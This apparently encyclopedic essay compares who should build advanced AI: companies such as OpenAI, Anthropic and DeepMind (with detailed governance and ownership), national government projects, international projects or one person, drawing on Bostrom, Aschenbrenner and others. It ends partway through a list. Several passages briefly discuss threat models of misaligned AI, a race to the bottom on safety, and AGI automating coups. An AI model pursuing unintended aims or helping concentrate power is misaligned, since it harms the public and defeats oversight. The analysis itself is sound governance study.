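# Who should build advanced AI: companies, governments, international projects or one person

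## Who builds advanced AI now, and what the alternatives are

A few companies, most of them American, build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. Several openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The debate over who should build such systems is more about institutions than engineering. A publicly traded company, a ministry, a treaty organisation and a firm with a single owner could all in principle train the same model, but they would have different reasons to hurry, and different people could stop them.

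For now, companies are the only known developers of frontier AI. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Bostrom (2025) wrote that he knew of no frontier project run by an international organisation, and of none publicly known to be run by a national government. A few competing companies with research origins develop frontier AI under light regulation, backed by product firms that supply money and computing power and sell the developers' models to users. Computing power matters because training and running a frontier model takes data centres full of specialised chips, and few organisations can afford to build them.

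### The developers and their backers

Google DeepMind has the simplest structure. It began in 2010 as an independent London laboratory, and Google bought it in 2014 and now runs it as a division. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared developers' legal forms in mid-2025 and listed DeepMind as part of Google, a public for-profit company. Google designs many of the chips, runs the data centres and sells DeepMind's Gemini models through its search engine, apps and cloud service. No charity or trust oversees the division. Google's executives can replace its head, and they answer to the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's shareholder votes.

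OpenAI has changed its legal form repeatedly. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit because they thought a charity could best pursue safe AGI without profit incentives getting in the way. They later added a for-profit subsidiary with capped returns to raise money. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of that subsidiary, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after outside pressure.

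OpenAI reached an agreement with the attorneys general (the chief legal officers) of California and Delaware in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove those directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The nonprofit's board dismissed him in November 2023 and reinstated him within days.

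At the time of the settlement, the companies reported that Microsoft held about 27% of the business and the Foundation about 26%. Share sales since then will have reduced both stakes. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, was OpenAI's only large supplier of computing power for years, but OpenAI has since added others, including Oracle and Amazon. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models through Azure and builds them into its Copilot assistants.

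It is unclear how long the settlement will last. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing without setting a date (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Fortune (2026) quoted an observer who would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the company's structure lowers the price investors offer.

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. It has disclosed more about its ownership than OpenAI has, because it had to before listing its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the offering raised $81.3 billion, the largest sum on record. A private sale to chip and cloud companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Alphabet, raised another $26 billion.

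After the listing, Amazon owned 14.7% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon's share would rise to 23.8% if it turned all of its convertible notes (loans that the lender can exchange for shares) into stock, but an ownership cap that Amazon chose not to waive keeps it lower. Both companies also supply Anthropic and compete with it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, observed that they rent Anthropic its chips, resell its models and sell rival AI. Anthropic also sends money back to its investors. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, it has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud, about $114.5 billion on Google's and $44.9 billion on Microsoft's over seven to ten years, and it must pay much of what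 it has promised its suppliers even if it doesn't use the capacity.

Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock in Anthropic, so neither can vote on who runs it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator, describes two special shares. One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, and lets the trustees elect and remove four of the seven directors. The other belongs jointly to the seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly. They would have to act through the directors they elect, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains.

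On paper, that gives the trustees the final say over the company's leadership, but only by a thin margin. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant on 7 October, shortly before the listing. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust's power over the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

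Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four who held office in October: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) considers them suited to good governance but not to AI safety in particular. He also concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees, voting together, can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust protects Anthropic's mission better from outside investors than from the people who run the company.

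### Why "research company plus product firm" no longer fits

A few years ago, a laboratory generally did the research, while a large firm paid for the computers and found the customers. In DeepMind's case, the two are now a single company. OpenAI itself now sells ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. Its president, Greg Brockman, told a conference that corporate customers bring in most of its revenue and that he thought it would be ready to go public in 2027, according to Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*, a Russian summary of a Reuters report.

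Anthropic has grown in the same way, but faster. It sells a chatbot, a coding agent and an office agent under the name Claude, and most of its income comes from businesses that pay by use. Daily Sabah reports that its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. The Tech Portal reports revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026.

Anthropic still depends on other firms' computers. The Tech Portal puts its total commitments to purchases and leases, nearly all of them for computing, at about $895 billion, against $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. Those commitments equal about thirteen years of sales at the pace of its third-quarter revenue, $16.96 billion. Anthropic warns investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or give up profitable business, and its legal form allows that. But a company with obligations this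 large could not stop selling for long.

Meta and xAI fit the description even less well, because one person controls each. Meta is a product firm that builds its own models, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of its votes, so the other shareholders cannot remove him. Elon Musk founded xAI and merged it into SpaceX, his rocket company, in early 2026. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed its shares that June, and Musk has kept control of it. The Future of Life Institute listed the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu as for-profit companies too. Private ownership is thus the norm even under an authoritarian government, though we can infer little from this about how far such a company could refuse the state.

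### The alternatives

In a government project, one national government owns or directs frontier AI development. Advocates usually have in mind the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Private firms might still do much of the work, but officials would decide what to build, who could use it and when to stop.

Soft nationalisation lies between that and the present arrangement. The state gradually gains control over private developers through contracts, equity stakes, rules and emergency powers, without taking them over. American politicians have suggested versions of it. According to a column in the Daily Maverick, President Trump suggested in June 2026 that the government take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, having taken 10% of the chipmaker Intel the year before. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on certain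 AI companies, payable in stock, which would go into a public fund with votes and board seats.

Several states would jointly own and govern an international project. Proposals borrow from two precedents in particular. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that its member states fund together, is a model for pooling research. Intelsat, the consortium through which governments built a shared satellite communications network, is a model for jointly owning and running a commercial service.

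Control by one person means that a single individual makes the decisive choices about frontier AI and nobody else can lawfully overrule or remove that person. The individual may own a company or rule a state. An autocrat does not need to own an AI developer, because he can give orders to a private one. Zuckerberg and Musk come close to this kind of control within their own companies, but they answer to courts and regulators and face competitors. An autocrat does not have to tolerate any of these constraints in his own country.

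Another option is to reform the present arrangement, which Bostrom regards as a rough approximation of a model he would like to see in fuller form. In that model, people worldwide could buy shares in AI companies, corporate governance would be stronger, and there would be legal barriers to expropriation.

### Four dangers

People who call one of these arrangements the safe one often have different dangers in mind, and an arrangement that protects well against one danger can protect poorly against another. Four dangers come up throughout the debate.

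The first is accidents and misalignment. A misaligned system pursues aims that its developers did not intend, but even a system without this problem can cause an accident if it has a fault and people rely on it. Both risks depend heavily on whether the developer has the time and the will to test its system. Competition may take away both, in what critics call a race to the bottom, where each developer cuts safety work for fear that a rival will get ahead.

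Theft and misuse concern what other people do with a system that works as designed. Anyone who copies the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has the model and can remove the developer's restrictions. A customer may also use an ordinary product to do harm, such as breaking into computer networks. Good security helps prevent theft but doesn't stop customers from misusing the product, so it also matters who gets access.

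Concentration of power means a few people gain control over decisions that others can no longer check or reverse. Rulers have always needed many people to do intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work, and those people could refuse. Bostrom points out that AGI could automate this work and could therefore be used to stage coups.

The developers disagree about this danger. In June 2026 Altman argued for spreading AI broadly instead of leaving it to a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). Anthropic, according to Daily Sabah, has argued that making AI less dangerous requires a smaller group of people to hold the money and the power to decide. Each position suits the company that holds it, so both statements are weak evidence. But the disagreement is real, because concentrating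 control may lead to more caution and also to less accountability.

The last danger is conflict between states. A government that expects a rival to reach AGI first might rush its own programme, sabotage the rival's or go to war. Bostrom thinks that foreign powers with shares in the leading company would benefit from its success, and so might be somewhat less willing to run a risky race against it.

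A government project could do well on some of the four and badly on others. Suppose that a state moved all frontier development to a guarded site, vetted the staff and sold nothing to the public. The weights would be much harder to steal, and there would be no customers to misuse the models. But legislators, journalists and independent researchers would also be shut out. The Manhattan Project worked in this way. Bostrom recalls that only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed. Harry Truman, the vice president, did not learn of it until Franklin Roosevelt had died. The secrecy was meant to keep the bomb from America's enemies, but it also left nearly everyone in a position to object unaware of the project. A rival state that could not see inside such a site would have to guess how far the work had got, and might well prepare for the worst.

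## The case for leaving development to companies

Few people who want companies to build AGI claim that companies are especially good at handling dangerous technology. They argue instead that somebody is going to build it, and that the other candidates would do worse or could not be ready in time. Set out in order, the argument is:

1. Someone will build AGI soon, even if some developers hold back.
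2. People who worried about its dangers founded the leading companies.
3. Companies answer to courts, customers, staff and the state.
4. Every realistic alternative is worse, or would take too long to set up.

The conclusion is that companies should go on building AGI, perhaps under stricter rules than they have now.

The first three premises are factual, though the claim that AGI is coming soon is a forecast. The fourth compares companies with governments, and the argument depends mostly on it, because a reader could accept the first three and still prefer a government project. The founders' worries are a reason to prefer companies only if the people running a government programme would worry less or be less free to act on their worries. Lawsuits and customers are a reason only if they restrain a firm better than elections and legislatures restrain a ministry.

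### Would someone else build it anyway?

OpenAI has publicly taken this view. In a 2023 statement quoted in the forum post *“Governance of superintelligence” by OpenAI*, the company wrote that stopping the creation of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". But it also proposed special regulation for the most powerful systems and wanted to exempt only the less capable ones.

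Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then spending a year at OpenAI working on safety, made a similar argument in an early 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. He said that whatever OpenAI declined to do, Facebook, Google or the Chinese government would do. He gave the example of image generators. OpenAI released DALL·E with an elaborate system for refusing requests for pornography, violence and pictures of Muhammad. Two or three months later Stable Diffusion came out, and people could use it to make all of these.

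The example supports a narrower claim than the premise, because OpenAI had already shown that such a system was possible and popular. We can't tell from it how long rivals would have taken if OpenAI had never gone first. Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies now compete with OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, so it is much harder to believe that nobody would pursue AGI if those three closed. Earlier in the decade, one could still argue this, on the grounds that only those three had a serious plan for reaching it.

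Even if the premise is true, it is mainly a reason for one company not to stop alone. If a law stopped every developer in a country, no domestic rival could take over, and the argument would depend on foreign developers, especially Chinese ones. The argument also applies to governments, since an official who expects a rival state to build AGI has as good a reason to start a national programme as a founder has to start a company.

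### Founders who feared what they were building

DeepMind's founders took the dangers seriously from the start. One of them, Shane Legg, wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. Another, Demis Hassabis, has said that as superintelligence came close he would want to pause work on improving performance and have the world's best mathematicians analyse the systems. A developer can pause like this and still finish first only if it is well ahead. A two-year lead, for example, would leave time for a year of testing. Observers have guessed that DeepMind hoped to gather the best researchers in one place so that it would have nobody to race against.

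Even if one developer does lead, the plan depends on that developer's managers knowing when their systems are about to become dangerous and how far behind their rivals are, and they may be wrong about both.

When OpenAI's founders announced their laboratory, they warned about how much damage human-level AI could do if people built or used it incorrectly. Altman also worried that rich people would use AI to replace workers and keep the gains, and a nonprofit seemed to offer some protection against that. But a second laboratory with the same goal made it less likely that a single leader could develop AI without rushing.

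Some of OpenAI's safety researchers left to found Anthropic, which they presented as the more careful company. One of them, Dario Amodei, had helped start OpenAI's safety group, as Aaronson recalls. Most of the $580 million that Anthropic raised in 2022 came from people who shared its founders' concerns about safety.

The premise about the founders is therefore true of these three companies, but it is a weaker reason for trust than it looks because the founders' worries led them to compete. Anthropic's founders evidently didn't think OpenAI's good intentions were enough. Each new company had a plausible safety reason to exist, but it also gave the others another rival to keep up with.

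In 2022 safety advocates outside the companies often had to explain why they did not campaign against AI companies the way environmentalists campaign against oil companies. A common answer was that a campaign would do the most harm to the companies that cared about its message. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic employed safety researchers and listened to them. If those companies slowed down, firms such as Facebook would take the lead, and Facebook's chief executive had called warnings about extinction irresponsible.

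Some advocates imagined that OpenAI would reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 and China in 2048, though they admitted that they had invented the dates. In that case, stopping OpenAI would gain four years and leave a less careful company in front. If the real gap were thirty years, stopping OpenAI would be worthwhile, because researchers might use the time to learn how to make such systems safe.

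Cooperating with the companies also had more immediate benefits. They paid for safety research and gave the researchers access to their newest models. Most AI researchers had no strong view about safety, and a hostile campaign might have turned them against it. Advocates also hoped that friendly companies would agree on rules for publishing dangerous results, help draft regulation and perhaps slow down together in the final stages of development. These arguments assumed that the safety-minded companies would keep behaving differently from their rivals, which their later conduct has put in doubt.

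### Aaronson's more limited defence

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Aaronson defended his decision to work at OpenAI, which isn't the same as defending development by companies. Friends had asked how he could justify OpenAI's existence when it had teamed up with Microsoft and baited Google into a race. He replied that his job was to make OpenAI's products safer. He put the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%, and thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. On balance, he wanted research to continue "with extreme caution".

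The essay doesn't compare companies with other builders, though Aaronson came a little closer to doing so in a comment beneath it. He wrote that many of his friends thought OpenAI was endangering all life on Earth, but that even they believed its leaders had good intentions. They didn't think those intentions would be enough.

In his interview with Filan, Aaronson said he expected the cost of training to keep the best models in the hands of a few developers. He thought this was bad for democratic control but good for safeguards such as watermarking, which hides a signal in a model's output to show that a machine produced it. If only three companies had the best models, only those three would have to be persuaded to use it. He called this a temporary solution, because by 2027 other people would have models as good as the best ones of 2023 or 2024 and could run them without any safeguards.

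Aaronson also said that he feared anyone deciding alone what goals AI should have. He distrusted secrecy because it keeps wrong assumptions from being corrected. He conceded that an AI project might one day have to become secret, as American nuclear research did around 1939, but he wanted to delay that as long as possible.

These are reasons to have a few developers who work fairly openly, but not reasons for them to be companies, since public agencies could also use watermarks and companies can be as secretive as ministries. Openness also had critics. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), Aaronson reported that most of the people who complained to him about OpenAI thought it was too open and blamed it for starting a race with Google.

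Aaronson was also sceptical of governments. In the spring of 2023 more than a thousand people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of larger models. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down* (2023), he challenged some of the signatories to say that governments should also have paused the printing press and radio, and should have been trusted to foresee the harms. Yet he accepted in the same essay that advanced AI might one day need safeguards like those for nuclear weapons.

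By 2024 Aaronson had moved further towards public control. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill Aaronson supported, and OpenAI was planning to end its nonprofit's control. He wrote in *Sad times for AI safety* (2024) that we can't leave AI to the free market, any more than we could have left thermonuclear weapons to it. Citing him in favour of company development without mentioning this would leave out his later view.

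### What holds a company in check

The premise that companies answer to others has better support. Bostrom compares AI developers with American arms manufacturers. The US government typically owns no shares in Lockheed Martin or Boeing, but it controls them more tightly than most private firms. It is their main customer, decides which of their employees may see secret information, and puts its own staff in their factories. Under the Defense Production Act, it can also make them prioritize its orders. Other governments can regulate an AI company's products at home or keep the company out of their markets. Customers can buy elsewhere, and employees can refuse to work there.

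Not all of these checks make a company more careful. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave unless he came back. In a sense the employees held the company to account, but they did it by defeating the board, whose formal duty was to put the mission first. Customers mostly want better models sooner, and a government that buys AI for its armed forces may want the same. States tightly control arms manufacturers partly to get the weapons they ask for.

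### Bostrom's open global investment model

Bostrom gives the most developed version of the comparative argument. In his model, one or more companies build AGI, people anywhere can invest in them, and a host government sets the rules. Bostrom takes the United States as his example of a host and imagines a single listed company, AGI Corp, with these features:

- Individuals, pension funds, charities and sovereign wealth funds (investment funds that belong to states) buy shares. Rival powers and their citizens may buy them too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country.
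- Shares come in classes with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Everyone can buy the one-vote shares. The company might sell the others only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and give some of the 1,000-vote shares to founders and other key parties.
- The board meets more often than an ordinary board and has its own means of checking what the managers do. The company may be a public benefit corporation.
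- The host government can block unsafe products, stop work on more advanced models until the company meets safety standards, and vet staff to prevent spying.
- The same government promises, ideally in laws and treaties, that it will not nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.
- The company keeps data centres in several countries so that no single state can seize them all.

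A further suggestion is a remote switch that would keep the American data centres running only while enough of the foreign countries holding cryptographic keys sent signed messages. No country could shut the project down alone, but a large enough group could if the US government broke its promises to investors.

In the one-company version, the government also helps AGI Corp get far ahead. It might subsidize the company, restrict competitors' access to chips and let the company buy its rivals without interference from competition law. The many-company version doesn't include this help and is closer to the present arrangement.

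Bostrom leaves open whether competition between AI developers is desirable. He reasons that if AGI is just another useful technology, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices. But if the main danger is misaligned superintelligence, the leading developer may need to pause, and close rivals would leave it no time to do so.

Bostrom leaves so much of the model open that it is hard to say what it would achieve. In a forum discussion with him, one participant complained that he credited it with advantages belonging to different policies, since a plan that required huge public spending and angered the companies could not also be cheap and acceptable to them. Bostrom answered that governments could buy shares but wouldn't have to, and that companies would probably mind this less than nationalisation. This is a fair reply about money, but it does less to settle who would hold power,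 because one protected company would distribute power very differently from several competing ones.

His claim that the status quo roughly matches the model is now stronger in one respect. When he wrote in June 2025, Alphabet and Meta were already publicly traded, but small investors could invest in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI only indirectly, for example by buying shares in SoftBank. Anthropic and xAI's parent company have since gone public, which lets far more people share in the profits, although founders still hold many of the deciding votes.

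### The double veto

Bostrom thinks his model could make extreme concentrations of power less likely because it creates what he calls a dual veto. In a government project, a step needs only the government's approval. When a private company develops AGI, the step also needs the company's approval. If a president wanted an AI system for spying on political opponents, he could order a government laboratory to build it, but a company could refuse and take him to court. The government, in turn, could stop a company from selling a tool for breaking into computer networks.

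A double veto held by the White House and a company helps only if one of them objects. If both want to move faster to beat China, neither will stop the other, and nobody else has a veto. Each must also be able to enforce its refusal. The Defense Production Act, which Bostrom mentions as one of the government's means of control, might let a president override a company's refusal.

The government cannot use its veto well if officials don't understand what they are blocking. Bostrom expects ordinary rule-making to be too slow if AI improves very quickly, so he suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, or stationing officials inside the company. This would give the government better information, but both sides could lose their independence. Executives may stop refusing government requests if they depend on public contracts, while officials who share the company's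 goals may stop objecting.

The number of companies also matters, because a president turned down by one can ask another. Bostrom similarly says that when one company forgoes a profitable but harmful product, a competitor may supply it. A single company's veto would therefore be most effective if only one company were building advanced AI, but that is also when the company itself would have the most power.

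When someone in the forum discussion asked whether data on corruption might show which sector deserves more trust, Bostrom doubted that academic research would help much. He thought the answer might depend on how much one trusts the particular people likely to lead the companies, compared with those who would control a government programme. If so, the case for companies could change with an election or a new chief executive.

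### Is world share ownership more equal than a national project?

Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, to challenge the common assumption that a public project would be fairer than a private one. The coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. To calculate it, one orders people from the smallest holding to the largest and plots the share of the total held by everyone up to each point. If B is the area under that curve, the coefficient is 1 − 2B.

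Americans make up about 4.2% of humanity. If they shared a national project equally and nobody else had a share, the curve would stay at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then climb in a straight line to 1. The area beneath it would be a triangle with base 0.042 and height 1, so B would be 0.021 and the coefficient would be about 0.96.

Bostrom suggests a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership. Standard databases do not measure this, so he starts from Credit Suisse's 2022 coefficient for world wealth, 0.889, and raises it a little because the rich own more of the world's shares than of its other wealth. In the United States, the richest 1% own 54% of listed shares but only about 35% of all wealth.

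The comparison depends heavily on how many people own shares. If the coefficient among shareholders alone were 0.7, the worldwide figure would be 0.92 only if about 27% of humanity owned shares. If only 14% did, it would be about 0.96, the same as for the American project. The estimate is plausible, but nobody has measured the figure, and a lead of 0.04 to 0.06 is small given that uncertainty.

For any project that a group shares equally, the Gini coefficient is 1 minus the group's share of world population. Americans and citizens of the European Union together are nearly 10% of humanity, so a joint project would score about 0.90, which is at least as equal as Bostrom's estimate for share ownership. A Chinese government project would score about 0.83 if every Chinese citizen had an equal say in it, but hardly anyone would conclude that such a project would spread influence more widely than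 share ownership does.

The Chinese case shows how much depends on the assumption that citizens have equal influence. Bostrom calls that assumption optimistic for the United States, but grants it to show that nationalisation looks unequal even on generous terms. This works as a reply to people who want an American project for the sake of global fairness. But the objection is to leaving out the rest of the world, so it would not apply to a project that included more countries.

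He adds that taxes on AI companies' profits would pay for public services in many countries, and that competition would pass some of the gains on to customers. But a government project could also sell its services cheaply or share its revenue abroad, and the calculation leaves out any benefit to foreigners from such a project.

### Do votes follow shares?

Bostrom applies his comparison to influence as well as money. That would make sense if shareholders' power matched the size of their holdings, but his own example allows the two to differ widely. If a company had only one-vote and 1,000-vote shares, the owners of the 1,000-vote shares could have a majority of the votes with just 0.1% of all shares, and about 91% of the votes with 1%.

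Existing companies also separate voting power from financial ownership, though less extremely. Amazon and Google hold non-voting stakes in Anthropic, and founders hold most of the votes at Meta and Alphabet.

If a handful of founders had 50.1% of the votes and the world's shareholders held the rest, divided as unequally as shares are now, the coefficient for votes would be 0.95 to 0.96. That would nearly eliminate the advantage over an American project. Even this figure understates the founders' power, because founders who vote together would win every ordinary vote.

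| Who shares the money or votes | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| All Americans equally | 0.96 |
| The world's shareholders, on Bostrom's estimate | 0.90–0.92 |
| Founders with 50.1% of votes, the world's shareholders with the rest | 0.95–0.96 |
| All Americans and EU citizens equally | 0.90 |
| All Chinese citizens equally | 0.83 |

Large investment firms concentrate votes further. Bostrom notes that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street control about a quarter of the votes in the companies of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. He compares them with elected politicians, who also act for many people. But citizens have one vote each and can vote politicians out. People who invest through a fund can usually only move their money elsewhere, and people with no savings don't have that option.

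He replies that people in poor countries would have little say in an AI company, but would probably have even less in the alternative, an American government project. This is persuasive about money, because a foreigner with a few shares would receive some of the profits, and a pension fund or charity could hold shares for people who can't afford them. It is less persuasive about influence, because they would have very little in a company and almost none in a government project.

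### Whether the host would keep its promises

Bostrom trusts established property law more than a new, untested institution. The commentator Mowshowitz objects that this approach depends on the rule of law and sound corporate governance, and that both are missing. The American proposals for public stakes in AI companies lend some support to his point about the rule of law. A promise not to expropriate would mean little if the next president or Congress could withdraw it.

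Bostrom acknowledges that politicians could find AI companies more tempting to seize than arms manufacturers, because AI companies might earn enormous profits while employing few people, and the public might blame them for lost jobs. He proposes giving many influential people a financial stake in the companies, so that investors at home and abroad would have a reason to oppose expropriation.

But the remedy could weaken the government's half of the double veto. Investors who would resist nationalisation would also lose money if officials halted a profitable model on safety grounds, so they could lobby against that too. Halting a model might become harder for the government as more politicians and their supporters own shares.

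The remaining argument is that every alternative is worse or too slow. The history of electricity gives this some support. Armies came to depend on electricity, but private firms did most of the early development, and no government needed a Manhattan Project for it. The historical record is mixed, though, because governments paid for much of the early work on computers and the internet.

Bostrom adds that an international project would need treaties and that its secrets could be hard to keep. He wants people to compare his model with realistic alternatives, and he says it could begin immediately. That is true of the parts that already exist, such as listed companies and foreign shareholders. Its distinctive protections would need new laws and in some cases treaties, and the remote switch would require the US government to let foreign governments turn off data centres in the US.

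## The case for a national government project, and whether one could be set up

The United States government is a possible counterexample to the claim that every alternative to companies is worse or too slow. It can tax, borrow, keep secrets and guard buildings, and it has run enormous technical programmes before. But the people who want it to take over frontier AI disagree about what it should do afterwards. Some want a defence programme that reaches AGI before China does. Others want to take a dangerous technology away from billionaires, and some of them don't think AGI is a sensible goal.

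### Security and command

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in June 2024. In *The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He calls this a forecast more than a recommendation, but he plainly thinks it should happen, writing that "no startup can handle superintelligence."

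His main reason is that the model weights could be stolen, which would leave a careful company with little benefit from its care. He expects China to make this theft a top priority for its spies and doubts that any private company could stop them. He thinks protecting the weights would take severe vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, work in sealed government rooms, limits on leaving the job, and state protection for the data centres.

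*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure a national programme, claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American developers. It also concedes that a national project would be hard to set up. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that it may be impossible to keep model weights from a determined state without government help.

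These are good reasons for the government to help guard the weights, but weaker reasons for it to decide what to build. American officials already vet the staff of private arms manufacturers, and they could do the same at an AI company that still chose its own products. Most of the security measures Aschenbrenner lists would also work at a private company that accepted them, though he thinks security alone makes a government project necessary.

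He also argues that if superintelligence turns out to be the most powerful weapon in the world, no chief executive should control it alone, any more than Elon Musk should control the nuclear arsenal. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American armed forces. He writes that the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them, which fairly describes what happened to OpenAI's board in November 2023.

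The comparison favours the government as long as those officers are still there to refuse. Aschenbrenner says in a footnote that a chief executive could stage a coup without his employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them. A president who had replaced his soldiers and civil servants with AI could also stage a coup without their help.

He fears a race to the bottom on safety in the most dangerous period, because American companies could slow down only by agreeing among themselves. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow when the situation changes every week. Someone would have to decide, on ambiguous evidence, whether to delay a training run by three months while China might be catching up. He admits he isn't confident a government project would be competent at this. A single American project would end the rivalry between American companies, but Chinese developers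 would still compete with it.

He expects the project to resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, or a joint venture between the developers, the cloud companies and the government, more than the government takeover its name suggests. The developers would merge more or less voluntarily. Congress would supply trillions of dollars, and the Senate might confirm the officials in charge to avoid the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. Once the danger had passed, the companies would sell civilian versions of the technology, much as Boeing used its work on bombers to build the 707 airliner.

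### The race with China

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged it in a November 2024 report to start a programme like the Manhattan Project, with the purpose of "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes this recommendation.

The argument for a national project is that if a lead of a few months could decide a war, a country cannot let companies set its pace, because they speed up or slow down for commercial reasons. A government could also combine the country's best chips and researchers in one effort, whereas several companies now train similar models separately.

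All of this depends on knowing how close the rival is. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their haste on inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress. Western observers have also overestimated Chinese AI. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, American technology shares fell sharply, but later analysis suggested that the model's performance was predictable from existing trends. The managers of a project that Congress funded to beat China would have a strong incentive to believe that China was close behind.

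### Public accountability

Security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders want a public project for nearly the opposite reason. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), they point out that the founders of both companies distrusted corporate AI and then built large corporations themselves. They argue that if investors decide the two companies can't make money, the government should take them over.

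Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. Public laboratories overseen by Congress would do the research, much as the American national laboratories do now. Local or regional bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities, under strict pricing rules. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories. The American ones would publish more than the companies do, take no money from advertisers, and train fewer models, because they would not need to impress investors. They would also work on making AI useful instead of pursuing AGI, which Schneier and Sanders consider fanciful and antisocial.

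This would remove much of the commercial pressure to hurry, but it wouldn't do what Aschenbrenner wants. A laboratory that trained fewer models and did so more openly would probably lose the race he describes and make its secrets easier to copy.

The plan also depends on a market failure that hasn't happened. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their offer price on their first day of trading. OpenAI had to accept less than it wanted in its autumn fundraising, but investors still put in $15 billion, according to *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, Interfax-Ukraine's summary of a CNBC report.

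The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to nationalize AI companies without waiting for a crash. In his October 2026 column, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of untrustworthy oligarchs. He cites a bill drafted by Anthropic that would let regulators block a model if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and reads it as permission to harm up to 50. That reading is uncharitable, but he has a real complaint that a company was proposing the level of harm at which the public could stop it.

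Many readers thought Ackerman was asking for a bailout. He replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the companies' owners should get nothing. He sees this as a matter of sovereignty, meaning that the public has to win any contest with the companies over who is in charge.

France offers a partial precedent. Between 1944 and 1946 it nationalised gas, electricity and coal. Hajdari recounts in *Public ownership of AI?* that about 200 companies had been generating French electricity and 1,150 distributing it, and that two competitors in Lyon sold incompatible kinds of current. A single state company could end that sort of waste. Only a few companies build frontier AI, so there is less duplication to remove, although Schneier and Sanders object to rivals training one giant model after another. The French example is better evidence that a democracy can take over an essential industry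 than that it should take over AI.

### A project designed for safety

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should take over AGI development. She asks how to make such a project less dangerous if it happens, and she proposes seven features after interviewing specialists in AI safety and governance:

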